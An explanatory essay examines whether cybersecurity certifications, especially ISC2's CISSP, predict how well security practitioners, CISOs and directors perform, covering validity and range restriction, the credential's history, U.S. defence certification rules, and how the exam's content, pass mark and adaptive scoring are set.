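# Cybersecurity certifications and whether they predict the performance of security leaders

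## What do security credentials certify, and what would it mean for them to predict performance?

An organisation grants a cybersecurity certification to someone who has passed an assessment of security knowledge or skill and, usually, has worked in the field for some years. The holder has to renew it, and the organisation can revoke it. The best-known general certification is the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP), which the membership body ISC2 runs. Employers ask for it when they hire people to audit computer systems or to run security departments. Similar credentials now exist for company board members.

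Finding out whether credential holders go on to do their jobs better depends as much on measuring performance as on understanding security, and the answer differs by job.

### Practitioners, CISOs and directors

Practitioners configure networks, review code, search logs for intruders and repair the damage intruders cause. The chief information security officer, or CISO, is the executive responsible for an organisation's overall security. A director sits on the board that oversees the executives. Directors have to judge whether the CISO's account of the risks is sound and whether the company is doing enough about them, generally without doing any hands-on security work.

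Even practitioners' jobs differ a good deal. The National Research Council's *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (2013), a study of whether the United States should make security a formal profession, describes roles that draw on computer science, psychology and management in very different proportions. For people who detect and respond to attacks, an adversarial mindset may matter as much as any set of technical skills. Participants in the council's workshops said that some of the most talented of these people had no formal education, training or certification, and might refuse to get any just to satisfy a hiring rule.

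The CISO's job is relatively new and unsettled. Organisations created the role in the 1990s, and a literature review, *What do we need to know about the Chief Information Security Officer?* (2025), describes research on it as nascent. Sadok and Reid's *An exploration into the requirements and responsibilities of CISO roles* (2025) analyses 50 British job adverts from 2022 to 2025. Employers listed certifications such as the CISSP as essential, along with five years' experience and good communication, but listed organisational leadership and management only as desirable. The sample is small, and students picked the adverts for a university assignment, so it is a rough guide to demand. Even so, these priorities seem at odds with the job the paper describes, which is largely to fit security to the needs of the business and mediate between technical staff and top management. The paper also notes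 that in May 2023 a former Uber security chief received three years' probation for covering up parts of a data breach, a failing that a certification exam probably could not have predicted.

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) profiles the CISSP as a mid-level certification covering technical and managerial knowledge, and lists jobs that use it, from network architect and security analyst up to chief information officer. One exam cannot fit all of these jobs equally well, so any claim that a credential predicts performance has to name the role. A network architect may use large parts of the syllabus every week. The same material will help a board director follow the CISO's presentation, but the director's own work is to press for evidence, compare security with other risks and notice evasive answers. Conversely, a good result on a course about board oversight would be poor evidence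 that someone can contain an intrusion.

### Certifications, certificates, licences and accreditation

"Certified" can refer to credentials that convey quite different information. The main distinction in the Institute for Credentialing Excellence's *Defining Features of Quality Certification and Assessment-Based Certificate Programs* (2010) is between certifying people and teaching them. In a certification, the assessment is independent of any particular course, and the certifying body cannot be the only provider of any training it requires. The credential expires unless the holder renews it, and the holder is subject to discipline. The CISSP fits this description. It must be renewed every three years, and ISC2 can revoke it if the holder knowingly breaks ISC2's code of ethics.

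A certificate of completion shows that someone finished a course, with or without a test. The institute puts courses that end in a test in a separate category, "assessment-based certificate programs", because their graduates have at least shown that they learned what the course set out to teach. A certificate of attendance shows only that the person was there. ISC2 sells instructor-led courses that prepare candidates for the CISSP exam, and a document recording that someone sat through one would be a certificate of completion, even if it looked like the certification itself. Such certificates generally do not expire, and by the institute's conventions their holders do not put letters after their names. This gives a reader of CVs a quick but fallible way to tell certificates from certifications.

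A licence is legal permission that a person must have to do the work. Under Singapore's Cybersecurity Act, for example, anyone who sells penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems) as a business needs one. The CISSP has no link to a licence. The distinction between licences and certifications is not always clear, though. Raymond, who writes on the design of credentialing exams, points out that American states often require public school teachers to hold a "certification", and that some states license radiologic technologists on the strength of a test that is nominally voluntary. A certification that every employer in a field demands has much the same effect on applicants as a licence.

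The ANSI National Accreditation Board has accredited ISC2's CISSP programme under ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people. This gives candidates and employers some assurance, because an outsider has checked how ISC2 runs the programme. But a properly run programme can still have an exam that doesn't predict how well people will later do their jobs.

### Why holders might do better

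Suppose that a survey found better results where security staff held a certification. There are several ways this could come about.

A certification could predict performance because people learned things while studying for the exam that they then used at work. It could also work as a signal, revealing ability that its holder already had. In that case, people who would have been good security managers anyway take the exam and pass, while weaker candidates fail or never apply. The official position of certification bodies is close to this second explanation. The Institute for Credentialing Excellence's *Understand the Difference Between a Certificate and Certification Program* describes certification as assessing knowledge and skills "previously acquired", and leaves instruction to certificate programmes. In practice, learning and signalling mix, since ISC2 also publishes a study guide and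 practice tests, and candidates presumably learn from them.

The remaining possibility is that certified managers do well because of their employers. Rich, careful companies may insist on certified staff and also buy better tools, hire more people and listen to warnings. Their certified managers would then get good results, but uncertified managers in the same jobs would have done just as well. Only learning and signalling make the credential informative about the person. To separate these effects from the employer's contribution, a researcher would want to compare holders with non-holders inside similar organisations, or follow people who change employers.

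A company choosing between two applicants has little reason to care whether the better one learned from the exam or was already good. The difference matters a great deal to a company that pays to certify its existing staff, or to a regulator that wants every sitting director to take a course. If the credential only reveals ability, certifying these people costs money without making them more able.

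### Content validity, predictive validity and the criterion

In exam design, "validity" refers to whether a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. An exam has content validity if it covers the knowledge and tasks of the job well; in the words of *Validation of educational assessments*, its questions are a "relevant and representative sample" of the tasks. Predictive validity is how well exam results forecast later job performance. To measure it, a researcher needs a criterion, which is a measure of job performance to compare with the exam results.

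*Content Validation Is Useful for Many Things*, an article on tests for selecting employees, argues that building an exam carefully around a job does not ensure that it will pick out people who will do the job well. According to the article, there is little empirical support for the idea that a closer match between test and job makes the test a better predictor. Part of the reason is that people who do well on one selection test mostly do well on others, so changing the content changes the ranking less than one would expect. The article grants that matching content to the job makes a test more acceptable and easier to defend. It covers selection tests in general, and a specialised security exam could behave differently, but that claim would need evidence.

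Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, locate the gap with the help of a framework from the measurement theorist Michael Kane. An exam result supports a decision about a person through a chain of inferences:

1. the score correctly records how the candidate did on the day;
2. the candidate would have done about as well on other questions from the same field;
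3. doing well on such questions goes with doing well in real work;
4. the result therefore justifies a decision, such as granting the credential.

Testing organisations put great effort into the early steps and usually have good evidence for them. It is much harder to show that exam results carry over to the workplace. Someone who picks the right answer on a multiple-choice test may not do the right thing at work, where performance also depends on communication, teamwork and the system around the person.

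Studies in medicine show that researchers can measure the predictive validity of a professional exam. Margolis and colleagues cite a finding that internal-medicine physicians with board certification (a voluntary credential on top of the medical licence) were five times less likely than uncertified ones to face disciplinary action. In another study, treatment by a certified internist or cardiologist was associated with 19% lower mortality among heart-attack patients. These are correlations, and better hospitals could account for some of the difference in mortality. A study with a stronger design used a policy change to compare physicians who had to keep renewing their certification with very similar physicians who did not. Care from the first group cost Medicare $167 less per patient per year, with no loss of quality. Two of the three authors work for bodies that run medical exams, so their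 summary calls for some caution, though readers can check the studies they cite. These findings do not by themselves show that security certifications predict performance.

Researchers can measure how well a credential predicts job performance only as well as they can measure the performance itself. Psychologists have worried about this "criterion problem" since the 1940s. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, recounts that hundreds of studies had accumulated before the profession acknowledged that it had built its tests far more carefully than the performance measures used to check them. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) lists the usual standards for a performance measure, or criterion, including relevance, practicality and closeness to the organisation's goals. Kane argues that if a researcher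 validates an exam by correlating it with another measure, that measure needs a validity argument of its own.

The National Research Council observed that the security workforce's contribution is hard to measure because a system's security depends on how people built and configured it, whether staff follow the rules, and how capable and interested the attackers are. A count of breaches, the obvious criterion, reflects all of these factors together. Supervisors' ratings are easier to collect, but a supervisor who admires credentials may rate their holders generously. For directors, it is unclear even what to measure.

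### What a correlation of 0.3 is worth

Researchers usually report predictive validity as a correlation, a number that is 0 when exam results are no help in guessing later performance and 1 when they fix it exactly. Take a correlation of 0.3, as an illustration and not as a measured value for any security exam, and assume that both exam scores and job performance follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution. The share of people who are above the median on both is then

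1/4 + arcsin(0.3) / 2π ≈ 0.25 + 0.048 = 0.298.

A candidate who scores above the median on the exam has about a 60% chance of also performing above the median in the job. This is the probability of being above the median on both, 0.298, divided by the probability of being above it on the exam, 0.5. For a candidate who scores below the median on the exam, the chance is about 40%.

An employer who filled a hundred posts from the upper half of scorers could expect about sixty above-median performers, compared with fifty from a random draw. That is a real gain over many hires, but a high score is weak evidence for a company appointing one CISO, and a good look at the candidate's record could easily outweigh it. Real credentials usually give the employer even less information, since a certificate shows only that the holder passed, and two holders may have had very different scores.

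### When nearly everyone holds the credential

Margolis and colleagues write that the best evidence for an exam would be that people who pass perform competently in practice and people who fail do not. Nobody can collect this evidence for a licence, because people who fail never get to practise. Certifications are easier to study this way, since uncertified people can work too, but this advantage shrinks as a certification becomes standard. When the people in a study hardly differ on an exam or credential, its correlation with performance comes out low even if it predicts performance well in the wider population, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

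Hiring by exam score can greatly weaken the correlation a researcher observes between scores and performance. If the correlation is 0.3 among all candidates, and employers hire only from the top half of scorers, it drops to about 0.19 among the people hired. If they hire only from the top tenth, it drops to about 0.13. The exam still predicts performance equally well across all candidates, but the researcher can't observe the performance of those who weren't hired.

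A yes-or-no credential similarly correlates less with performance when almost everyone holds it. Suppose that among 100 security managers, holders outperform non-holders by half a standard deviation (the usual unit of spread). The credential's correlation with performance is about 0.24 if 50 of them hold it, but only about 0.11 if 95 do. With 95 holders, only five managers are left to represent those without the credential, so the margin of error on the comparison more than doubles and a gap of that size becomes hard to tell from chance.

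A weak correlation between certifications and performance among serving CISOs could therefore mean that the certifications are useless, or that range restriction has hidden a strong relationship. Telling the two cases apart takes data from a more varied group, such as people earlier in their careers. A company choosing its next CISO faces a simpler version of the problem if every candidate on the shortlist holds the CISSP, because the certification can't help it choose among them.

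## How did certification help make security an occupation?

In the mid-1980s the CISSP did not exist, and few companies treated security as a job of its own. It was mostly a side duty for generalists in computing departments. The people who created the first security certifications wanted to make it a separate occupation, so they had to define that occupation before they could test anyone for it.

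### The auditors' head start

Auditors of computer systems had already done something similar. Their association, now called ISACA, incorporated in Los Angeles in 1969, when companies were starting to rely on mainframes. In 1975 it published *Control Objectives*, a guide to good practice in auditing and controlling data processing. It introduced the Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA) credential in 1978. More than 200 people earned it after the first exam in 1981.

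ISACA therefore wrote down what counted as good work before it examined anyone. This was probably easier for auditors than it would have been for security staff, because auditing already had standards and a recognised place in companies.

### Why practitioners founded ISC2

Idaho State University (2009), one of ISC2's founding organisations, says that by the mid-1980s a group of practitioners wanted a certification that would maintain a common body of knowledge and shared values. They also wanted security staff to report to senior management instead of to the IT department, and to have more say over company policy and risk management.

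In 1986 the university hosted a workshop for six other organisations interested in professionalising computer security. Two years later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and an association of federal security educators held a conference there about a standard curriculum. The organisations had competing agendas, and the participants agreed to form a consortium to reconcile them. The consortium became ISC2, a non-profit corporation, in 1989. The university published this account while celebrating its own role. A special interest group within the Data Processing Management Association also has a claim to have brought the founders together.

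The wish to report to senior management had as much to do with status as with skill, which is common when an occupation organises itself. *Approaches to Professionalization*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 2013 study, lists the historical goals of professionalisation, which include improving work, earning public trust, raising the occupation's status and limiting the supply of labour for its members' benefit. A credential can do a lot to raise an occupation's status without predicting how well its holders will work.

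### Writing the field down

In April 1991 ISC2 appealed for volunteers to write exam questions. Van Wyk's *Systems Security Certification information* (1991) forwarded the appeal to an online discussion list about computer viruses. The appeal named seventeen topics, including cryptography, access control and telecommunications security, but also physical security, investigation, law, ethics, organisational structure and policy development. ISC2's *30 year anniversary of CISSP* (2024) dates the first finished version of this Common Body of Knowledge to 1992.

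The list gave people from different backgrounds a shared vocabulary. Someone who had only managed passwords on a mainframe could see what else the job was supposed to involve, and a university could plan a course under the same headings. Because the list covered law and organisational structure, it also supported the founders' case that security was partly a management job.

When a certification is new, nobody holds it yet, but somebody has to set the standard. ISC2 dealt with this by letting experienced people skip the exam. According to the notice that van Wyk circulated, applicants needed eight years of related experience in the previous ten, including at least five working directly in information systems security, and at least a year in each of four or more of the topics. The fee was $250, and the offer closed at the end of August 1991.

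According to Idaho State University, about 500 people applied, and the 300 who qualified became the first CISSPs. That is hard to reconcile with ISC2 (2024), which says the CISSP launched in 1994 and had 46 holders in its first year. Perhaps ISC2 counted only people who had passed the exam, which it had hoped to hold by September 1991.

Experience was a reasonable substitute when there was no exam, but years in a job only roughly indicate how well someone did it. The body of knowledge also began as experienced practitioners' opinion of what mattered. They may well have been right, but this procedure did not check their opinion against results at work.

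The founders also wanted common ethical standards. According to the National Academies, members can lose a credential for violating some ethics codes, while other codes merely come with membership of a society. ISC2's code is enforceable, which matters to an employer giving a new hire access to all its systems. But a narrowly written code could rule out legitimate offensive work or make it harder to hire reformed hackers. Participants in the council's workshops gave no examples of ethical violations that had been a problem, so it is hard to tell how much difference the code makes.

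### Rival bodies and a career ladder

The CISSP was of little use to beginners. ANSI's *ISC2 Certified Information Systems Security Professional* states that it is not meant as a first route into the field. In June 2003, ISC2 partly addressed this with an associate program, reported in Help Net Security's *International Information Systems Security Certification Consortium (ISC)2 Announces Associate Program* (2003). People who passed the exam without the required experience could call themselves Associates of ISC2 while they gained it. This gave employers some evidence about junior applicants and gave the applicants a reason to stay in the field.

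Other organisations offered credentials for other career stages. CompTIA, a technology trade association, offered Security+ to people earlier in their careers. The SANS Institute, a training organisation, created the Global Information Assurance Certification (GIAC) series, which covers narrower technical subjects. In 2002, ISACA introduced the Certified Information Security Manager (CISM) for people who run security programmes. Help Net Security's *ANSI Accreditation Awarded to CISA and CISM Certifications* reports that more than 5,200 people earned the CISM in its first two years. It also reports that over 19,000 people registered for the June 2005 sitting of ISACA's older exam for auditors, 40% more than in 2004.

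Together, the certifications formed something like a career ladder. A newcomer could see which credential to aim for next, and an employer could put one in a job advert without working out in detail what the post required.

Certifying bodies that compete for candidates also have a reason to launch new exams quickly. *What's in a certification*, an opinion piece in Computerwoche, argues that the GIAC series started well in a few technical areas and then expanded too fast. Its writer sat the two exams for GIAC's Information Security Officer credential and found repeated questions and spelling mistakes. This is one candidate's experience of early exams and doesn't show what the current ones are like.

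### Accreditation and the Pentagon's rule

The US government took an early interest in the CISSP. AFCEA, an association for people in military communications and electronics, reported in the early 2000s that security had "broken out of the generalist's domain" and that ISC2 had set up an advisory board of 13 senior managers from civilian and national security agencies. *NSA Plans New Security Certification* (Mark, 2003) reported that the National Security Agency signed a five-year contract with ISC2 in March 2003 for a new security engineering credential, which required candidates to hold the CISSP already.

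In June 2004 the CISSP became the first information technology certification to be accredited under ISO/IEC 17024. *ISO endorses key security certification*, a news story from that month, reports that boards, auditors and regulators were increasingly asking companies to prove they had taken proper care over security, including in their choice of security managers. Companies could show them an accredited certification as evidence. This gave companies a reason to value certification for defending their hires, separate from whether it helped them choose better managers.

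Accreditation soon became valuable for another reason, a Defense Department requirement. The department made its Directive 8570.1 official in August 2004 and approved it for implementation in December 2005. According to Help Net Security's *(ISC)2's SSCP Credential Earns ISO/IEC 17024 Accreditation*, the directive required staff in "information assurance", roughly what people now call cybersecurity, to obtain a commercial certification accredited under ISO/IEC 17024.

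The directive sorted posts into technical, managerial, and architecture and engineering categories, and the department recognised the CISSP in all three. Other accredited certifications could also satisfy the rule, so the National Academies' chapter overstates it by describing the directive as requiring the CISSP itself.

For people in these posts, a voluntary credential now worked much like a licence, though only with one very large employer. A certifying body needed accreditation to sell them exams, and Help Net Security described the accreditation of a second ISC2 credential as meeting the department's new requirement. The rule guaranteed demand for certifications, so the number of people who earned them because of it is not evidence that certified staff did the work better. By 2013 the department was re-evaluating its certification requirements.

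Directive 8140 has since replaced 8570. It sets qualifications for particular work roles instead of broad categories, and it covers general IT staff and supporting roles as well as security specialists. In 2024 the department approved the CISSP and its accompanying training programmes under 8140. In 2026 people can still enter many defence posts with a certification, but approved training can also count. Matching qualifications to roles is an improvement in principle, but only performance data could show whether the department has matched them well.

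### What Homeland Security asked in 2013

While another department was requiring certifications, the Department of Homeland Security wanted to know whether the whole field should become a profession. It paid for the National Research Council study and had posted three questions on its website: whether cybersecurity was ready for professionalisation across the nation, which jobs this should apply to and how far, and whether the federal government should lead the effort alone.

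The council's committee of eight held workshops in Washington, San Francisco and San Antonio, and met about 25 more people at a gathering connected with a federal scholarship programme. Speakers came from universities, certifying bodies, companies and government agencies, and the committee "heard almost every imaginable point of view". It also reviewed earlier reports on the workforce, but its evidence was mainly testimony from people with experience in the field, some of whom sold credentials or had built careers on them.

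Homeland Security's brief had included performance-based measures, but the committee left performance assessment out because nobody had addressed it at the workshops. It suggested that the topic would deserve more attention later. The study is therefore useful for judging when an occupation is ready for formal requirements, but it doesn't establish whether certified people do better work.

### Two conditions for professionalising an occupation

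The final chapter, the National Academies' *Conclusions, Recommendation, and Criteria for Professionalization of Cybersecurity*, sets two conditions for each occupation within the field.

The occupation must first be well defined. Its core knowledge and skill requirements should be stable enough for people to judge its members against an agreed standard, although the rest of the field may keep changing. It should also have clear boundaries with other occupations, a career ladder connected to the credentials, and agreed ethical standards. An occupation does not need all of these, but it is readier the more it has.

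There must also be credible evidence of a deficiency in the current workforce, which may be a lack of skills, public doubt about practitioners' legitimacy, or a lack of accountability. The committee wanted anyone proposing a new requirement to identify each deficiency separately, make a compelling case that the proposed mechanism would fix it, and show that the benefits would exceed the costs.

The history of the certifying bodies bears mostly on the condition that an occupation have well-defined characteristics. ISC2 and its rivals had written bodies of knowledge and ethics codes, and had put together a rough career ladder. They had produced less evidence about deficiencies in the workforce and how to remedy them. A shortage of skilled staff, for example, justifies a compulsory exam only if there is evidence that people who pass tend to have the missing skills, and that employers would gain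 at least as many good people as they lost.

### The costs

The committee took the supply of workers seriously because demand already exceeded it. A credential can attract people by making the career more visible, but the money and time it requires will keep others out. It can also drive away people who already do the work. An IT administrator who has gradually taken on security work and then faces a new exam may go back to general IT.

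Another drawback is false certainty about who is best for a job. An employer that relies too heavily on certifications may screen out the self-taught experts whom workshop participants had praised. The National Academies note that organisations with little security expertise may value credentials most, because they find it hardest to judge applicants themselves. By the same reasoning, they are the least likely to notice when they have misjudged an applicant because of a credential.

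Workshop participants disagreed about how much this mattered. Some thought the CISSP was useful for showing that an applicant had a minimum level of knowledge. Others said they could find very highly qualified people without it, so requiring it would needlessly shrink the pool of applicants. A few sometimes left their certifications off their CVs because some employers thought less of applicants who listed them. Both views could be right for different jobs, but the workshops produced no figures on how often each was.

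The committee also worried that exams could become obsolete, because experts need a while to agree on what an exam should cover and attackers may change their methods before the experts finish. It used "ossification" for a related problem, in which people stop developing their skills once they have met the standard. It suggested testing fundamental concepts, splitting the field into narrower specialties, updating exams faster and making holders renew. ISC2 makes holders renew and scheduled a revision of the exam's content for April 2024, but renewal only protects against ossification if people learn something from it.

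### Too young and too varied

The National Research Council concluded that the occupations within cybersecurity had "not yet sufficiently crystallized into specific professions". The technology and the threats were changing too fast to risk the rigidity that comes with professional status. The work was also too varied for one set of rules, because the workforce ranged from specialists in large security departments to IT support staff who handled security among other duties. A requirement that suited the specialists could be pointless for the support staff.

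The founders of ISC2 seem to have taken the opposite view more than twenty years earlier, when supporters of a certification were arguing that information security was mature enough for one. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because the founders proposed a voluntary credential that employers could ignore. The council was considering professionalisation by governments and other bodies, where a mistake would do more harm, and was happy for individual employers to require certifications if they found them helpful.

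The committee found a compelling and widely accepted case for professionalisation in only one area, digital forensics for use in court. The work there is comparatively narrow, and law and procedure already define much of it. Even so, two federal organisations told the committee they had opposite policies on certification. One wanted all its forensic experts certified to make them more credible witnesses. The other discouraged certification because a capable expert might fail an exam and then have to explain the failure to a hostile lawyer. Both organisations were thinking about how a credential would look in court, which is separate from how well an examiner recovers evidence.

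The committee thought licensing was premature. A licensed civil engineer who approves a bridge can say with some certainty that it will stand under stated conditions, but nobody could say the same of a computer system, because the engineering was less reliable and attackers would be looking for a way in. The committee accepted that parts of the field might become ready for licensing later. In the meantime, it suggested that encouraging credentials might work better than requiring them, since encouragement would raise quality over time without cutting off the supply of staff.

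### Growth without a settled profession

In *Professionalizing the National Cyber Workforce*, CompTIA welcomed the study for its wide consultation. CompTIA had taken part in the process and, because it sells certifications, had a stake in the outcome.

The field still has not settled the question. A later briefing for security executives, The CyberWire's *Are we a trade or a profession?*, says cybersecurity has a "crisis of identity" and traces the discussion back to the 2013 study. Governments can regulate parts of the work without resolving the question. Singapore's licence for businesses that sell penetration testing does not determine who may be a CISO, but it applies to a fairly well-defined service, which is roughly where the council's conditions would suggest starting.

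Certifications have nevertheless kept spreading. According to Idaho State University, most of ISC2's founders expected to certify a few thousand people at most. CISSP holders alone numbered more than 165,000 by March 2024 and 191,036 in December 2025. All nine of ISC2's certifications now have outside accreditation, which, according to ISC2's *Why CISSP Is the Gold Standard* (2024), is next due for renewal in 2029. The British CISO job adverts that Sadok and Reid collected suggest the same trend among employers.

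These figures show that the credential has market value, but they are weak evidence about performance. A certification will gain holders whenever large employers require it, whether or not the holders do better work. Higher pay for holders would also be hard to interpret, because full CISSP holders must have several years of experience, and experienced people generally earn more anyway. Even if certified people earned more than others with the same experience in similar jobs, the reason could just be that employers needed certified staff to satisfy a client or a contract.

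## What does a CISSP holder have to prove?

To become a CISSP, a person passes an exam, documents about five years of work in security, gets someone to confirm that record and promises to follow a code of ethics. To remain one, they pay a yearly fee and log hours of further learning. An employer learns quite different things from these steps.

Anna, a hypothetical network administrator, has spent four years at a company setting up firewalls and deciding which staff can access which systems. She has a bachelor's degree in computer science and has never managed anyone.

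### Five years of work, or four

Under ISC2's *Experience Requirements*, Anna needs five years of full-time work in at least two of the exam's eight subject areas, or domains. Her job covers two of these, network security and identity and access management, so all four years count. Part-time work of at least 20 hours a week and paid or unpaid internships would also count.

According to ISC2's *CISSP Experience Waiver Updates* (2026), a relevant degree or another approved credential can replace one year of the experience the CISSP requires, but a candidate with both still saves only one year. ISC2 revised its list of approved credentials in April 2026. To qualify, a credential must have a public exam outline and at least a 90% match with two or more CISSP domains. It must also have either accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024 or a reputable issuer and a supervised exam. The list includes CompTIA's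 early-career Security+ and three credentials from a single security vendor, Zscaler. These credentials mostly show knowledge, which the CISSP exam already tests, so accepting them in place of a year at work slightly weakens the experience requirement.

The rule requires time in the job, regardless of how well the candidate did it. Anna would qualify even if her network had been badly run. She also qualifies without having led a team or managed a budget, which should worry an employer who treats the CISSP as evidence that someone is ready to be a CISO. In the six domains where she has no experience, the exam will be the only evidence of her competence.

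### Who decides what the exam covers

ISC2 (2021) describes five stages of exam development that together take at least 15 months: job task analysis, item mapping, item writing, standard setting and publishing. An "item" is an exam question.

The job task analysis determines what the exam covers and how heavily. ISC2 (2024) typically runs one every three years. Volunteer experts meet to review the exam outline, remove outdated tasks and recommend changes, and ISC2 combines their judgements with survey data. The weights in ISC2's *CISSP Certification Exam Outline Summary* are currently as follows:

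| Domain | Weight | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Security and risk management | 16% | Governance, law, business continuity, suppliers |
| Asset security | 10% | Classifying, keeping and destroying data |
| Security architecture and engineering | 13% | Design principles, cryptography, fire prevention |
| Communication and network security | 13% | Network design, remote access |
| Identity and access management | 13% | Logins, permissions, removing old accounts |
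| Security assessment and testing | 12% | Audits, penetration tests, reviewing logs |
| Security operations | 13% | Monitoring, incidents, recovery from disasters |
| Software development security | 10% | Secure coding, judging purchased software |

Most of what a CISO does in the boardroom belongs to the first domain, which has the largest weight but makes up less than a sixth of the exam. Even in that domain, many of the topics are things a candidate should "understand", such as privacy law or the requirements for different types of investigation. An exam can test that understanding more easily than it can test whether the candidate could persuade a reluctant chief executive to delay a product launch.

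ISC2 has revised the exam outline about every three years, with versions taking effect in April 2018 (*CISSP Certification Exam Outline*, 2018), May 2021 and April 2024 (*Changes to CISSP Exam Weighting*, 2023). If ISC2 keeps to this schedule, a subject that becomes important just after one job task analysis could wait about four years to enter the outline, because the next analysis would be three years away and ISC2 would then need more than a year to prepare the exam. New material can enter the exam sooner if it fits under an existing heading, because ISC2 holds workshops several times a year to update its questions. Artificial intelligence appears only twice in the current outline, once as an example of a trend to cover in staff awareness training and once as a kind of defensive tool.

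Members who hold the certification do most of the work of developing the exam. According to ISC2's *Exam Development*, members must hold the certification to join the workshops where they revise topics, write and evaluate questions, and set the pass mark. ISC2 does not pay them, but they typically earn 21 of the credits they need to renew their certifications.

Using practitioners is standard practice in certification and keeps the exam close to the work. But it also lets people who have already passed decide what the next candidates should know. Talented people who never wanted the certification take no part, and neither do the executives and directors who rely on a CISO's advice. The procedure gives the exam reasonable content validity as practising members see the job, but it does not identify which of the listed tasks separate good security managers from poor ones.

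ISC2 also tries out new questions on real candidates. Every CISSP exam contains 25 unscored questions, which candidates can't distinguish from the scored ones. The answers show how hard a question is and whether people who do well on the rest of the exam tend to get it right, but not whether those people do well at work.

### Setting the pass mark

ISC2's *Candidate Information Bulletin* (2024) explains that a group of CISSP holders sets the pass mark with a modified version of the Angoff method, a common procedure in certification. The group imagines a candidate who is only just competent. For each question, every expert estimates the proportion of such candidates who would answer correctly. An expert's pass mark is the sum of their estimates, and the group's is the average across experts:

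pass mark = (1/J) × Σⱼ Σᵢ pᵢⱼ

Here J is the number of experts and pᵢⱼ is expert j's estimate for question i. Suppose three experts judge a test of four questions. The first gives estimates of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, which add up to 2.4. If the other two experts' totals are 2.6 and 2.2, the average total is 2.4, so a candidate needs three correct answers to pass.

ISC2 reports the pass mark as 700 on a scale that runs to 1,000, but a score of 700 does not mean that a candidate answered 70% of the questions correctly. ISC2's *Exam Scoring FAQs* explains that the pass mark stays at 700 for every version of the exam so that the standard stays the same when the questions change. ISC2 does not fix the share of candidates who pass, so everyone who took the exam in a given year could pass if they were all good enough.

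The procedure's weak point is its reliance on an imaginary candidate, because experts can agree closely on what a just-competent person would know and still be wrong about how much knowledge the job needs. Checking their judgment would require comparing how well people who scored just above and just below the passing score do their jobs after some years. ISC2's account of the procedure includes no such comparison.

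### How the adaptive exam works

On exam day, Anna shows two forms of identification and has the veins in her palm scanned, so an employer can be fairly sure that she sat the exam herself. Most questions are multiple choice. For others, she may have to do a calculation, put steps in order or click on part of an image.

The exam is adaptive, which means that the computer chooses each question in light of her earlier answers. Someone who easily answers hard questions reveals little by answering easy ones, so an adaptive exam can be shorter. According to ISC2's *CISSP Computerized Adaptive Testing*, the change cut the maximum length from six hours to three, and the number of questions from 250 to as few as 100. The exam proceeds like this:

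1. Anna gets a question well below the passing standard.
2. After each answer, the computer re-estimates her ability from all her scored answers so far and the difficulty of those questions.
3. It picks a next question that she should have about a 50% chance of answering correctly, while keeping to the domain weights.
4. She answers it and cannot go back to change her answer.
5. Once she has answered 100 questions, the computer checks after each answer whether it can stop.

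ISC2's candidate documents do not give the scoring formula. A standard choice in testing is the Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the candidate's ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When ability and difficulty are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. In this example, the passing standard is 0 on this scale, and the computer starts with an uncertain estimate of −1.5 for Anna's ability (a standard deviation of 1.5). The estimate after each answer is her most probable ability given her answers so far and the starting estimate. Her first six scored questions might go as follows.

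| Scored question | Difficulty | Answer | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.50 | Right | −0.77 |
| 2 | −0.77 | Right | −0.20 |
| 3 | −0.20 | Right | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.27 | Wrong | −0.11 |
| 5 | −0.11 | Right | 0.21 |
| 6 | 0.21 | Wrong | −0.07 |

Three right answers lift Anna's estimated ability above the passing standard, and one wrong answer drops it below again. After six answers, the 95% margin of error is still about 1.5 in either direction. Later answers move the estimate less and less. After n scored questions, the margin is roughly 3.9/√n, or 0.45 after 75 questions.

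That is the earliest the exam can end, since 75 scored questions plus the 25 unscored ones make 100. Suppose Anna's estimate is now 0.30. The interval around it, −0.15 to 0.75, includes the passing standard, so she gets more questions. By her 95th scored question, the estimate has risen to 0.42 and the margin has shrunk to 0.40. The whole interval now lies above 0, so she passes after 120 questions in all. A candidate with an estimate of 0.60 after 75 scored questions would have passed immediately, and one with −0.60 would have failed.

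If the computer never reaches 95% confidence, the exam ends at 150 questions and the final ability estimate determines the result. A candidate with an estimate of 0.05 would pass, although under this model there is nearly a 40% chance that their true ability is below the standard. Under ISC2's *Candidate Information Bulletin* (2025), the final estimate also determines the result when time runs out, if the candidate has answered the minimum of 100 questions. Under the harsher rule in the 2024 edition, a candidate who ran out of time failed if the estimate had dipped below the standard at any point in the last 75 scored questions.

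The questions get harder for people who do well, so everyone answers about half correctly, and ISC2 warns candidates that many of them will feel they did badly. This method efficiently determines whether someone is above or below the passing standard. But θ is only the ability to answer questions like these, and measuring it more precisely does not make it a better measure of job performance.

### What an employer learns from a pass

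Anna's report says that she passed but gives no score, so a narrow pass looks the same as an easy one.

Passing the CISSP exam does not establish that a candidate is good at all eight subjects. ISC2's outline describes successful candidates as "competent in the following eight domains", but the exam is compensatory, so strong answers in one domain can make up for weak ones in another. According to the 2025 bulletin, ISC2 may pass a candidate who is below proficiency in a lightly weighted domain. The shortest exam also has room for only seven or eight scored questions on software development security, too few to estimate anyone's knowledge of it precisely. An employer who needs that knowledge should ask about it in the interview.

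Anna could also have failed and tried again. ISC2 makes candidates wait 30 days after a first attempt, 60 after a second and 90 after a third, with at most four attempts in 12 months. Retakes are fair to people who had a bad day or have since learned more, but they also help candidates slightly below the standard. If such a candidate has a hypothetical 30% chance of passing by luck each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once in four is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. The certification itself doesn't show employers how many attempts the holder needed.

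ISC2 does not publish the exam's pass rate, which would help show how selective the exam is. Destination Certification, which sells exam preparation, warns in *What Is the CISSP Passing Score?* that online estimates vary widely because they come from surveys, small samples or training providers' marketing. A pass rate alone would not settle much, since it depends on who takes the exam as well as how hard it is. Combined with figures for first attempts and retakes, it would let outsiders judge how meaningful a pass is.

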